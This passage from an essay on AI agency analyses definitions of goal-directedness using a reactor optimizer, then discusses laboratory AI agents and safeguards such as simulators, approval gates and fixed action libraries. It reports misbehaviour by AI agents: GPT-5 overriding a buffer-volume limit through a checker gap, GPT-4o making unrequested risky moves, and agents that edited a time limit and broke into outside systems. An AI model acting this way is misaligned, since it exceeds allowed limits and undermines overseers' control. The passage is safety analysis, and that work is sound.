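They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible goals for an agent were the four balloons, and the possible rules for a device were reactions to the last move and whatever was directly ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach without aiming for it.

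A thermostat is harder to classify because it can be described about equally simply as a device ("If the room is too cold, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the room close to the chosen temperature"). Orseau and colleagues therefore place it "on the knife edge" between the two.

The reactor's optimizer is a similar borderline case. In this framework, an agent can be uncertain about its environment, update its beliefs from evidence, and give no weight to later rewards. An agent with the surrogate's beliefs and the goal of beating the record in the next experiment would choose exactly the recipes that expected improvement selects. Someone who attributes those beliefs and that goal to the loop can therefore predict all 32 choices it makes after the eight starting experiments. But the program is also short, and anyone who has it can predict the same 32 recipes by following its rule, which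 is to fit the model, compute the scores, and run the recipe with the highest score.

Whether the loop is easier to describe by its rule or by its goal can depend on what the observer knows. A visitor who has never seen the code would struggle to state the rule but could easily guess that the goal is high yields. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a clearer case. It can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Its goal can be stated in one sentence, whereas describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

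Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this approach is of little use when few behaviors are possible. Suppose a loop makes a single choice among eight temperatures. Stating the temperature takes three bits, as does picking one goal out of eight, so naming a goal doesn't shorten the description. The objection is much weaker for the full reactor, where listing 32 choices among 10,000 recipes takes about 425 bits.

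They also object that the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake luck for purpose, as with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The same mistake could occur in the laboratory if the reactor's controls jammed on the recipe with the highest yield. Suppose an observer considers four goals, each with a different best recipe, and 10,000 rules of the form "always run this recipe". The jammed reactor's behavior has a probability of 1/4 under the goals and 1/10,000 under the rules, so the odds are 2,500 to one that it is an agent. The mistake would be rare, because a random jam would match one of the four goals only once in 2,500 times. But watching the reactor for longer would never correct it, because both descriptions always predict the same recipe.

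### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and the jammed reactor would keep running the same recipe if the chemistry changed.

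A thermostat fails this test by itself. If somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. An engineer who knew about the rewiring would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer learns.

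The reactor loop can count as a goal-directed agent even if we ignore its designers' contribution. Suppose the chemist switches from a catalyst that works best at 120 °C to one that works best at 80 °C. If she kept running the best recipe from the last campaign, the temperature would stay at 120 °C. A loop that starts a new campaign will measure higher yields near 80 °C, refit its surrogate and settle there. If she switches catalysts halfway through a campaign, the loop will probably get there more slowly, because its surrogate is still partly fitted to results from the old catalyst.

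This verdict depends on treating each experiment as a separate trial from which the loop learns. If the whole campaign is treated as a single trial instead, the policy is the program that turns any table of past results into the next recipe, and a new catalyst doesn't change that program. The loop would then not count as an agent, for the same reason that a finished policy from reinforcement learning doesn't. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the model includes and how finely it divides them. Treating each experiment as a separate trial seems more useful for judging safety, since the recipe is what affects the laboratory.

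The loop adapts only to changes that affect its measurements, so it wouldn't respond if a recipe's smell began to delay next month's maintenance. The definition can also identify a system's target. A quantity is a target in its own right if the system still responds to changes in how the quantity is produced after the quantity has stopped affecting anything else. Yield fails this test because the loop stops responding to it if the detector breaks and reports 50 percent whatever is in the tube. Strictly speaking, the loop's target is therefore the reading. If a chemist leaves the reading out of her diagram, however, the procedure labels yield as the target.

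The surrogate's narrow scope doesn't guarantee that the loop has no aims involving people. Kenton and colleagues show why with a system that recommends articles. An earlier proposal had such a system maximize clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past users' behavior, a change in how recommendations affect people changes the model, and then the recommendations.

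The reactor's surrogate model is also learned from data. Suppose some recipes smell, a technician responds by turning up the cooling, and the extra cooling raises the yield of the same run. If she stopped, the yields of the smelly recipes would fall and the loop would move to others. By this definition, the loop would be influencing her in a goal-directed way, even though its model contains only four settings and a yield.

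### Scoring a choice among eight settings

A yes-or-no answer does not show how strongly a system pursues its goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

This requires a prediction of how an imperfect pursuer of the goal would behave. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random way of choosing that achieves this level on average, because anything less random would add assumptions that the goal doesn't justify. When there is only one choice to make, the probability of each option is then proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is how well the option serves the goal. If β is zero, all options are equally likely. As β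 grows, the best option becomes nearly certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the real choices best:

score = highest value over β of the average of [ln p(choice) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(choice) is the predicted probability of the option the system chose, and n is the number of options. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the chemist has settled everything except the temperature, and the campaign's last experiment must use one of eight temperatures. One gives a yield of 80 percent and the other seven give 60 percent. The optimizer's formula is deterministic, but measurement noise and the starting recipes vary between campaigns, so the optimizer doesn't always finish at the same temperature. Over many campaigns, it chooses the best temperature 80 percent of the time and each of the other seven about 2.9 percent of the time.

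A β of about 0.167 predicts exactly these frequencies. The natural logarithms of 0.8 and 0.029 are −0.22 and −3.56, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−3.56), or −0.89. A random guess gives ln(1/8), or −2.08. The score is the difference, 1.19 nats. The maximum is 2.08 nats, which the loop would reach if it always chose the best temperature.

The score measures how strongly the loop's choices indicate that it is pursuing yield rather than choosing at random. At 1.19 nats, each choice we observe typically multiplies the odds that it is pursuing yield by about 3.3, and ten such choices multiply them by about 150,000.

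The score also depends on the yields of the loop's wrong choices. Suppose the eight yields are evenly spaced from 45 to 80 percent and the loop chooses each temperature as often as before. A system that aims for yield but sometimes errs should usually err by choosing the second-best option. At the best-fitting β, it would choose that option about 25 percent of the time, but the loop chooses it only 2.9 percent of the time. The goal therefore predicts the loop's choices less well, and the score falls to about 0.84.

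### What raises and lowers the score

The maximum score for one choice rises with the logarithm of the number of options. It is 0.69 nats for two options, 2.08 for eight and 9.21 for the reactor's 10,000 recipes. A loop that found the best of 10,000 recipes 80 percent of the time, with the other recipes equally good and equally likely, would score about 6.87. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, less than the optimizer that gets one temperature in five wrong. A loop in a laboratory with few settings may therefore score low only because its choices can provide little evidence of goal-directedness.

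An easier goal also lowers the score, because success is weaker evidence of what the agent was aiming for when there are more ways to succeed. If four of the eight temperatures give a good enough yield, and the loop always chooses one of those four at random, it scores only ln(8/4), or 0.69, even though it never fails. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to reach a goal at the edge of a grid. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8.

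The score is zero for anything the system's choices can't affect. If the loop's choice of temperature can't change the price of catalyst, its score for a low price is zero, however much a low price would help the laboratory. That fits the argument from restricted actions, but the loop could still score high for outcomes it can affect.

For example, suppose the best of the eight temperatures is also the only one that gives off a smell. The loop then scores 1.19 for making a smell as well as for yield, because both goals predict the same choices. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. The chemist could add a filter that removes the smell, or change the catalyst so that a different temperature gives the best yield. If the loop still chooses the temperature with the best yield, then it was pursuing yield.

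A loop that reliably picks the worst yield scores as high as one that reliably picks the best, so reversing the objective needn't change the score. Any deterministic system, even a program that reads 40 recipes from a fixed list, also gets the maximum score if the goal is defined as taking the actions it takes. The score is therefore informative only for results, such as yield, that the definition of the actions doesn't already determine.

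Exploration complicates this further. Halfway through a campaign, the loop may run an uncertain recipe with a predicted yield of 66 instead of a more predictable one at 70. This looks like a mistake if its goal is a high yield in the current run, but it is the right choice if its goal is to beat the record. The same behavior can therefore score low under one reasonable description of the chemist's objective and high under another.

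### Performance compared with capability

If a worse detector reduced the optimizer's success rate in the eight-temperature example from 80 to 50 percent, with the errors still spread evenly, its score would fall from 1.19 to 0.41, even though the software would be the same and would still do as much as it could with the readings.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

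(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance)

A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it solves the task badly. With eight temperatures, random choice finds the best one 12.5 percent of the time. If the optimizer finds it 50 percent of the time, and that is the most anyone could achieve with the poor detector, the optimizer scores (50 − 12.5) / (50 − 12.5), or 1. If a language model's results on separate subtasks imply that it could succeed 80 percent of the time, but it succeeds only 60 percent of the time, it scores (60 − 12.5) / (80 − 12.5), or about 0.70.

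Everitt and colleagues found gaps of this kind when they asked language models to build block towers. The models could measure each block's height as often as they liked, but each measurement had some random error. They took fewer measurements when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The researchers tested the models in early 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness.

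The definition is awkward to apply to a fixed optimizer because it requires a separate account of what the optimizer could have done. If its capability is only to fit a Gaussian process and maximize expected improvement, it always uses that capability fully and scores 1. Even the simplest program would get this top score on that account. If its capability also includes planning several experiments ahead, because the same computer could do so, the optimizer scores less than 1 whenever planning would have found a better recipe. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI using unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal. But the reactor's optimizer can score 1 even if none of its 10,000 recipes provides such means.

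### Beliefs and foresight

Some definitions of an agent require signs of reasoning as well as success. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes), Biehl and Virgo (2022) define a system as an agent if we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and its actions are the best ones for some goal given those beliefs. The beliefs must change exactly as Bayes' rule requires when new evidence comes in, but they don't have to be true. The definition doesn't depend on the system's designers.

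The surrogate is unusually easy to interpret this way because it already consists of probabilities for the yield of each recipe. A Gaussian process follows Bayes' rule exactly if the chemist fixes the kernel and its settings in advance. Many programs instead re-estimate those settings from the data after each experiment. The updates may then be only approximately Bayesian, and Biehl and Virgo exclude approximate updates.

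Whether the loop's actions are the best ones depends on the goal. Expected improvement is the best rule for a goal that counts the next improvement and gives almost no weight to later ones. It isn't generally the best rule for reaching the highest yield after 40 experiments, because it doesn't account for what a result would reveal about later choices. Under this definition, the loop can be an agent that pursues the next result, but not one that pursues the chemist's goal for the whole campaign.

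Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for foresight more directly. They compare how likely a policy is to arise under three procedures. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. The third does the same, but with a reward function that rewards only a small part of the environment, so reaching the rewards often requires planning several steps ahead.

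A reactor with three recipes, A, B and C, has 27 possible policies for what to run after each recipe. A random draw produces the policy "always run C" once in 27 times. Random rewards produce it once in three times, because each recipe is equally likely to be the best, so the policy is nine times as likely under a goal as under chance. But sparse rewards also produce it once in three times. Because every recipe is available at every step, reaching the best one never takes foresight, so comparing random rewards with sparse rewards gives no evidence of foresight.

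In Xu and Rivera's tests on small simulated environments, policies rated as more goal-directed tended to reach more states and avoid staying where they were, two tendencies associated with power-seeking. A policy cannot show either tendency in a reactor that returns to the same condition after every run.

### Six abilities of a stronger kind of agent

In *AGI safety from first principles*, a series of essays on artificial general intelligence, the philosopher Richard Ngo (2020) starts from the kind of AI that might be dangerous. He argues that neither maximizing expected utility nor Dennett's approach captures what matters about goal-directed behavior. He also separates the objective that designers give a system from the system's own goals. Yield is clearly the objective that designers gave the reactor. Ngo proposes six abilities that bear on whether a system has goals of its own: self-awareness,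 planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

The reactor's optimizer lacks self-awareness, since its surrogate has no variable for the optimizer or its place in the laboratory. It also lacks planning, because it compares single experiments and never sequences of them. It lacks scale, meaning sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future, because its score covers only the next result from one tube.

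The optimizer does better on the other three criteria. Consequentialism means choosing actions by the value of their outcomes, which the optimizer does to a very small degree when it ranks recipes by their predicted results. It is coherent because it uses one formula for every choice, so no part of it can work against another. Its flexibility is limited because it can use the data to choose any recipe in the grid, but if the grid contains no good recipe, it can't propose a different solvent or check whether the detector is faulty.

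Kenton and colleagues describe Ngo's agents as agentic in a much stronger sense than their own, and note that each ability leaves room for interpretation. For example, a two-step acquisition function chooses a recipe only for what the result will reveal. This is a kind of planning, but the plan is just one experiment longer than a one-step function's, so most people would hesitate to say that the optimizer has gained a new ability.

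Replacing the optimizer with a language model makes a bigger difference. In the dye experiments, Claude Opus 5 showed much more planning and flexibility than a Gaussian process, though it had no more control over the equipment. A loop can therefore become much more of an agent in Ngo's sense without any change to its action space.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could fit the same system equally well.

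One of their reasons is that behavior rarely settles how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Likewise, the reactor's 40 recipes might fit the goal of a high yield, a high reading, a high yield by Friday, or a high yield of whatever the detector mistakes for the product. These goals would lead to very different behavior if the loop had more options.

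Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples concern goals for which every action is equally good. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it runs, running at random is as good a way to reach it as any. MacDermott and colleagues' rule that nothing can be goal-directed toward what it can't affect may deal with this case, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how one formalizes "affect". Similarly, if every recipe in the laboratory uses the same amount of electricity, choosing recipes at random is an optimal way to use electricity.

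Inspecting a system's internals may not settle whether it is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because the networks were tiny and more powerful classifiers might have succeeded, but it does show that a network's goal need not be obvious from its weights.

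The reactor is easier to assess than a neural network because the chemist can read its code. She can see, without inferring it from behavior, that the acquisition function takes in a number called "yield" and favors recipes that may raise it. She needs chemistry to determine how that number relates to the contents of the tube. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that calling this a goal is still a choice. But once the chemist has specified a change, such as a new catalyst or a broken detector, she can test whether the loop's recipes would change, and the result doesn't depend on what she calls the loop.

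### The verdicts together

The table assumes the original reactor, with a Gaussian process, expected improvement and no carry-over between runs.

| Definition | What makes a system an agent | Verdict on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal predicts its behavior better than an input-output rule | Borderline; depends on what the observer knows |
| Kenton and colleagues | It would choose differently if its actions had different effects | Agent, if each experiment is a trial; strictly, it targets the reading |
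| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal predicts its choices better than chance | Goal-directed toward yield: 1.19 of 2.08 nats in the example |
| Everitt and colleagues | It uses its capabilities fully | Fully goal-directed, if its capability is only to maximize expected improvement |
| Biehl and Virgo | It has consistent beliefs and acts optimally on them | Agent for the next result, but generally not for the whole campaign |
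| Xu and Rivera | Its policy suits sparse rewards | More than chance, but no evidence of foresight |
| Ngo | It has six abilities, to a high degree | Lacks self-awareness, planning and scale |

Under several of these definitions, the loop is an agent with respect to yield, but it is still harmless in the sense that it doesn't seek resources or resist being switched off. So we can't explain its safety by saying it isn't an agent unless we specify which kind of agent we mean.

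The stronger definitions do support the explanation. An optimizer that can't represent itself, compares only single experiments and ignores everything beyond the next reading will not work out a plan to keep a technician away. But these limits are mostly the same as the limited model and the one-step choice, so saying that the loop isn't a strong agent summarizes those two features and doesn't identify a further protection.

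The explanation also depends on which optimizer the chemist uses. If she replaces the Gaussian process with a language model but keeps the same pumps, four settings and yield objective, she can no longer assume that the optimizer lacks self-awareness or planning.

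## What happens when a laboratory's set of actions grows

A language model that can only choose settings still can't do more than the pumps and heaters allow. Many laboratories now let their models take other kinds of action, and each new kind removes something that the earlier safety arguments relied on, even if the scientific objective stays the same.

### Choosing settings

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks kept GPT-5 close to the narrow role. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the model designed mixtures that make a protein outside living cells, aiming to lower the cost per gram. GPT-5 produced plate designs, files listing the volume of each ingredient to put in each well of a plastic plate. A program checked that each design used permitted volumes and available ingredients and included the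 required controls. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the robots, and people prepared and loaded the ingredients. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures and reached a cost of $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result.

The reachability argument still works here, but it has to cover all the mixtures together. If a mixture can contain 20 ingredients at ten volumes each, there are 10^20 mixtures, far too many to assess one by one. But each well is meant to hold 20 microlitres, less than half a drop, of ingredients that the staff chose, which limits the harm any of the mixtures could do.

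### Choosing among instruments

Suppose the chemist lets an agent move samples between a heater, a freezer and a machine that seals plates. An open plate may be safe in the heater, and a sealed plate may be safe in the freezer, but a sealed plate could burst in the heater. Checking each instrument separately is no longer enough, because one step can make the next one dangerous.

As a laboratory adds actions, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinates more than 20 kinds of instruments in biological experiments with over 11,000 steps, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Twenty instruments give 380 ordered pairs of different instruments to check, and longer sequences add more.

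Instruments are also shared, so using one now can affect who uses it later. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* chose which of 28 samples to inject into an analytical instrument, and in what order. Two of its requests failed because another session was using the instrument, and the software deferred a third because the 20-run queue was full. Once an agent has a queue to manage, it no longer has the same options each round, so the bandit argument doesn't apply.

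### Composing a protocol

A protocol is the sequence of operations that makes up an experiment. With 20 operations to choose from, there are about 10 trillion possible ten-step protocols, and checking one per second would take more than 300,000 years. The chemist can't find the worst permitted experiment by checking every protocol in advance, so software has to check each one when the agent proposes it.

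*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that simulates each part of a protocol before the robot runs it. VERID keeps a digital model of the robot's worktable, including the position of each container and the volume of liquid in it. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent then used seven tips.

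A simulator can catch only the problems it models. Another VERID protocol passed the simulation but dispensed and mixed the liquid at the very bottom of each well, which left concentrated dye there. Each of 11 steps should have diluted the dye by a factor of 2, but for three of the four dyes the factor was only about 1.4 to 1.5. At 1.45 per step, 11 steps would dilute the dye by a factor of about 60 instead of 2,048. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the full explanation by watching a video of the wells.

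Sometimes nobody can predict what an operation will do. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), language models prepared the tip of a microscope that images single atoms with a very sharp needle. An agent could read and set only the values that a person had listed, and call only the listed actions, such as a voltage pulse. Two models each completed the job without human messages, in 71 and 116 minutes. In the 116-minute run, one pulse made the tip worse, and a later pulse of the same voltage and length sharpened it.

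Preparing a tip produces no scientific result by itself and is worthwhile only because it makes later measurements possible. An agent facing a pure bandit problem has no reason to prepare in this way. Tip preparation is harmless, but it shows that an agent composing its own protocol can have good reason to pursue something as a means to its end.

### Writing code for the equipment

An agent that writes code can do whatever the computer running the code allows, not just the operations somebody has listed. The chemist can therefore no longer assume that something outside the planner enforces the limits. An early example is Coscientist (2023), which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes as a combination of GPT-4, literature search, code execution and laboratory automation.

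*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA, a system that operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. A language model writes Python code that moves the tip and takes the images. The researchers wanted to keep the model away from laser alignment and certain calibrations, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They withheld the documentation for those functions and told the model to use only documented ones. This is a weak barrier because a model that has learned a function's name elsewhere could still call it unless the interface blocks the call.

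AILA can also make up to 20 attempts to repair faulty code. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of driving the tip into the sample, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 attempts would be about 18 percent. King says more generally that a false sentence is merely undesirable, while a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by separating writing the code from running it. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. In the standard's four published pilots, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the agent wrote a fixed script that then ran without it. People can read and test such a script before relying on it, but the agent may still have to experiment with the equipment while working out what to write. TechRadar's *Anthropic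 reveals its view of how AI agents should interact* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude handling hardware in an "exploratory manner, much as a scientist would".

### Ordering materials and services

Preparing for later experiments would not have helped the reactor's algorithm, partly because no experiment could add to its options. Purchases can expand a laboratory's options. GPT-5 never ordered anything in the Ginkgo campaign, but it kept suggesting new ingredients in its notebook entries. Staff asked it to rank the suggestions, bought the commercially available ones, and added them to the list it could use, while the objective remained the cost per gram.

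In the flow reactor, adding one ingredient at ten possible levels, including zero, would increase the number of possible recipes from 10,000 to 100,000. If the reactor's optimizer had a purchasing account, it would have an incentive to buy. GPT-5 would have had the same incentive if it had placed the orders itself.

A laboratory's set of equipment can grow in the same way. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) describes a "self-building laboratory" from the University of Toronto, in which an AI works out what equipment is present and missing, then plans the robot's movements and sets up the experiment.

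Outside services can let an agent bypass the limits on a chemist's own equipment. Ginkgo's laboratory, for example, is a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that other people specify remotely. An agent with an account at such a laboratory could order a reaction at 200 °C even though the chemist's own heater stops at 150 °C. Every check on her equipment would still work, but the experiment would be subject to another organization's limits.

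### Mistakes and unwanted means

The earlier test for harm also helps classify failures. If the agent would do no worse on its objective after somebody undid the unwanted action, the action was probably a mistake. Most failures that researchers have measured in these laboratories are mistakes.

Mandal and colleagues tested four language models on 100 tasks that required a real atomic force microscope or its data. GPT-4o completed about 65 percent and GPT-3.5 about 33 percent. Faulty code was the most common cause of failure for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often gave a task to the wrong part of the system. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

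When researchers told GPT-4o only to change the cantilever, the small arm that carries the tip, it also made potentially risky tip movements. Mandal and colleagues call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking", and this kind of failure may matter more than the rates. The movements did nothing for the task, so they were a mistake, but they could have broken the tip as easily as a deliberate shortcut.

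*Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, scores choosing the right action separately from carrying it out. In its weighing task, a robot adds standard weights until a scale shows the target, for example adding 50 grams when the scale shows 150 and the target is 200. A system driven by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. With only ten trials, the result is consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. Some other controllers moved a weight successfully but picked the wrong one.

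Agents can also misread the state of their equipment. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, the motor that moves the microscope's tip jammed. The agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto glue and ordered longer moves. Even after the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres.

The Ginkgo campaign contains the clearest example of an unwanted means. Each well needed 2 microlitres of a standard buffer within its 20-microlitre limit. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the buffer volume to make room for more of the other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. Smith and colleagues count this as a hallucination, along with a unit error that left another plate with only glucose and ribose in its wells. The two seem different to me because the unit error ruined the experiment, whereas the override would have given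 GPT-5 more room to pursue its objective if it had worked.

These were the only two flawed designs that Smith and colleagues found among 480. That is a good record, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5 would use unwanted means in general, because the plate format allowed so few of them. The override got through a gap in the checking program, and the researchers then closed that gap. The software agents described earlier, which edited a time limit and broke into outside systems, had many more opportunities to use unwanted means.

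### What can replace a short list of actions

With **physical limits**, a laboratory lists permitted conditions instead of permitted recipes. *Safe-SDL* writes each limit as a formula over the laboratory's state, such as its temperatures, pressures and robot positions, and permits only states that satisfy all the formulas. Before an operation runs, the software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the result against the limits. If any stage fails, it cancels the operation and restores the previous state, as a database does with a failed transaction. This can restore software records and reservations, but it can't unmix two liquids. The Model Hardware Standard also stores limits, such as the maximum speed and angles of a robot arm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

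If a program outside the planner enforces limits like these, the laboratory's actions are restricted again, but only against hazards that somebody has written down. The checks in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* cover things such as the injection budget and approved instrument methods, but not whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, so a dangerous sample could pass all of them.

**Fixed libraries of operations** are closer to the original reactor. In *LabEvolver* (2026), a general model interprets the scene and plans, then carries out the plan through a set of laboratory skills. Cheng and colleagues' software rejects any action that isn't on its list, and blocks actions that would change the instrument's state until a person enables them. These restrictions hold even when the planner chooses a bad action. But permitted actions can still be dangerous in combination, so a laboratory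 with a fixed library still needs to check whole protocols.

Human approval works only if software decides when the agent needs it. If the agent has to recognize that a request goes beyond the protocol, the safeguard depends on the judgment it is supposed to check. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a researcher approved the objective, method, injection volume, budget and permitted samples once, then separately switched on the agent's ability to act. When the agent tried to make an injection before the switch was on, the software refused, and the agent posted a request for the researcher instead.

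Approving whole campaigns also saves a lot of time. At two minutes each, reviewing the agent's 465 tool calls would have taken a researcher 15.5 hours, and reviewing only the 31 injections would have taken about an hour. With a single approval for the campaign, the agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. Mandal and colleagues decided against human review of risky actions because waiting for people would slow the system.

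People can also bypass approval rules. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised its budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record without going through the approval step. It did no harm, since the researcher wanted it, but a limit that people can change this way is only as secure as access to the record. The team also never tested its emergency stop during the physical campaign.

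Other safeguards, such as written instructions, withheld documentation, and agents that review one another, rely on the planner's judgment from the start. Review among agents worked well in one case. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that chose their own research question and tested a prediction about quantum spins in diamond. The first experiment agreed with the prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal was drifting. The agents called the result inconclusive and changed the measurement protocol without relaxing their criteria for success. This is encouraging evidence about their judgment, but such review doesn't limit what agents with worse judgment could do.

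### Whether wider actions are worth the risk

The best argument for allowing more actions is that a fixed list can leave out an action that an experiment needs. One of Cheng and colleagues' agents searched for 222 minutes without finding a clean area of the sample. A person then turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the agent could not do, and the agent finished in another 29 minutes.

In the same case, before the chemist stepped in, the agent had recommended replacing or reshaping the tip, which may already have been close to good enough. If the chemist had given the agent every tool it asked for, it might have removed a usable tip and still had a dirty sample.

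The Ginkgo campaign provides stronger evidence, because several ingredients that GPT-5 requested ended up in the best mixtures. Their exact contribution is hard to measure, since the staff also improved the DNA and cell extract and gave GPT-5 internet access and the best published recipe. Delley and colleagues argue more broadly that fixed workflows hold back automated biology, where even a protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences. R&D World also reports that one team ran its dose-response experiments about three times faster with the Model Hardware Standard.

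But an agent doesn't need direct control of everything to bring these benefits. GPT-5 got its new ingredients through requests, and people kept control of the purchases. Researchers similarly supervise Google's laboratory agents by reviewing the molecular sequences, checking the protocols and watching the robots, according to 张梦然 (2026) in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. In one screen, those agents found what appeared to be a better molecule, but an added control showed that it didn't recognize its target.

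A laboratory can go further and put a narrow optimizer beneath the general planner. The planner reads the literature and proposes a reaction and a range for each setting. Once the chemist approves the proposal, an ordinary Bayesian optimizer chooses the 40 recipes. The reactor is then as restricted during the campaign as it was at the start, and the chemist reviews one proposal instead of 40 recipes. *La Agente Óptima* already uses a language model to supervise Bayesian optimization in this way.

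The division may reduce performance only slightly. In simulated repeats of the Toronto injection campaign, Claude Opus 5 typically found the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. However, when it had enough injections to measure all 28 samples, it measured them in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st. The researchers didn't compare it with a Bayesian optimizer, which might have done as well and would have taken much less than the 10 to 24 minutes the model often spent reasoning per campaign.

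The narrow optimizer protects the laboratory only within the limits it receives. If the planner can change the temperature range or start another campaign by itself, it can treat each campaign as one action in a longer plan and use it to prepare for the next. The chemist therefore has to approve the planner's changes between campaigns as well as the recipe limits within them, and she needs a separate check on anything the planner sends to suppliers or outside laboratories.
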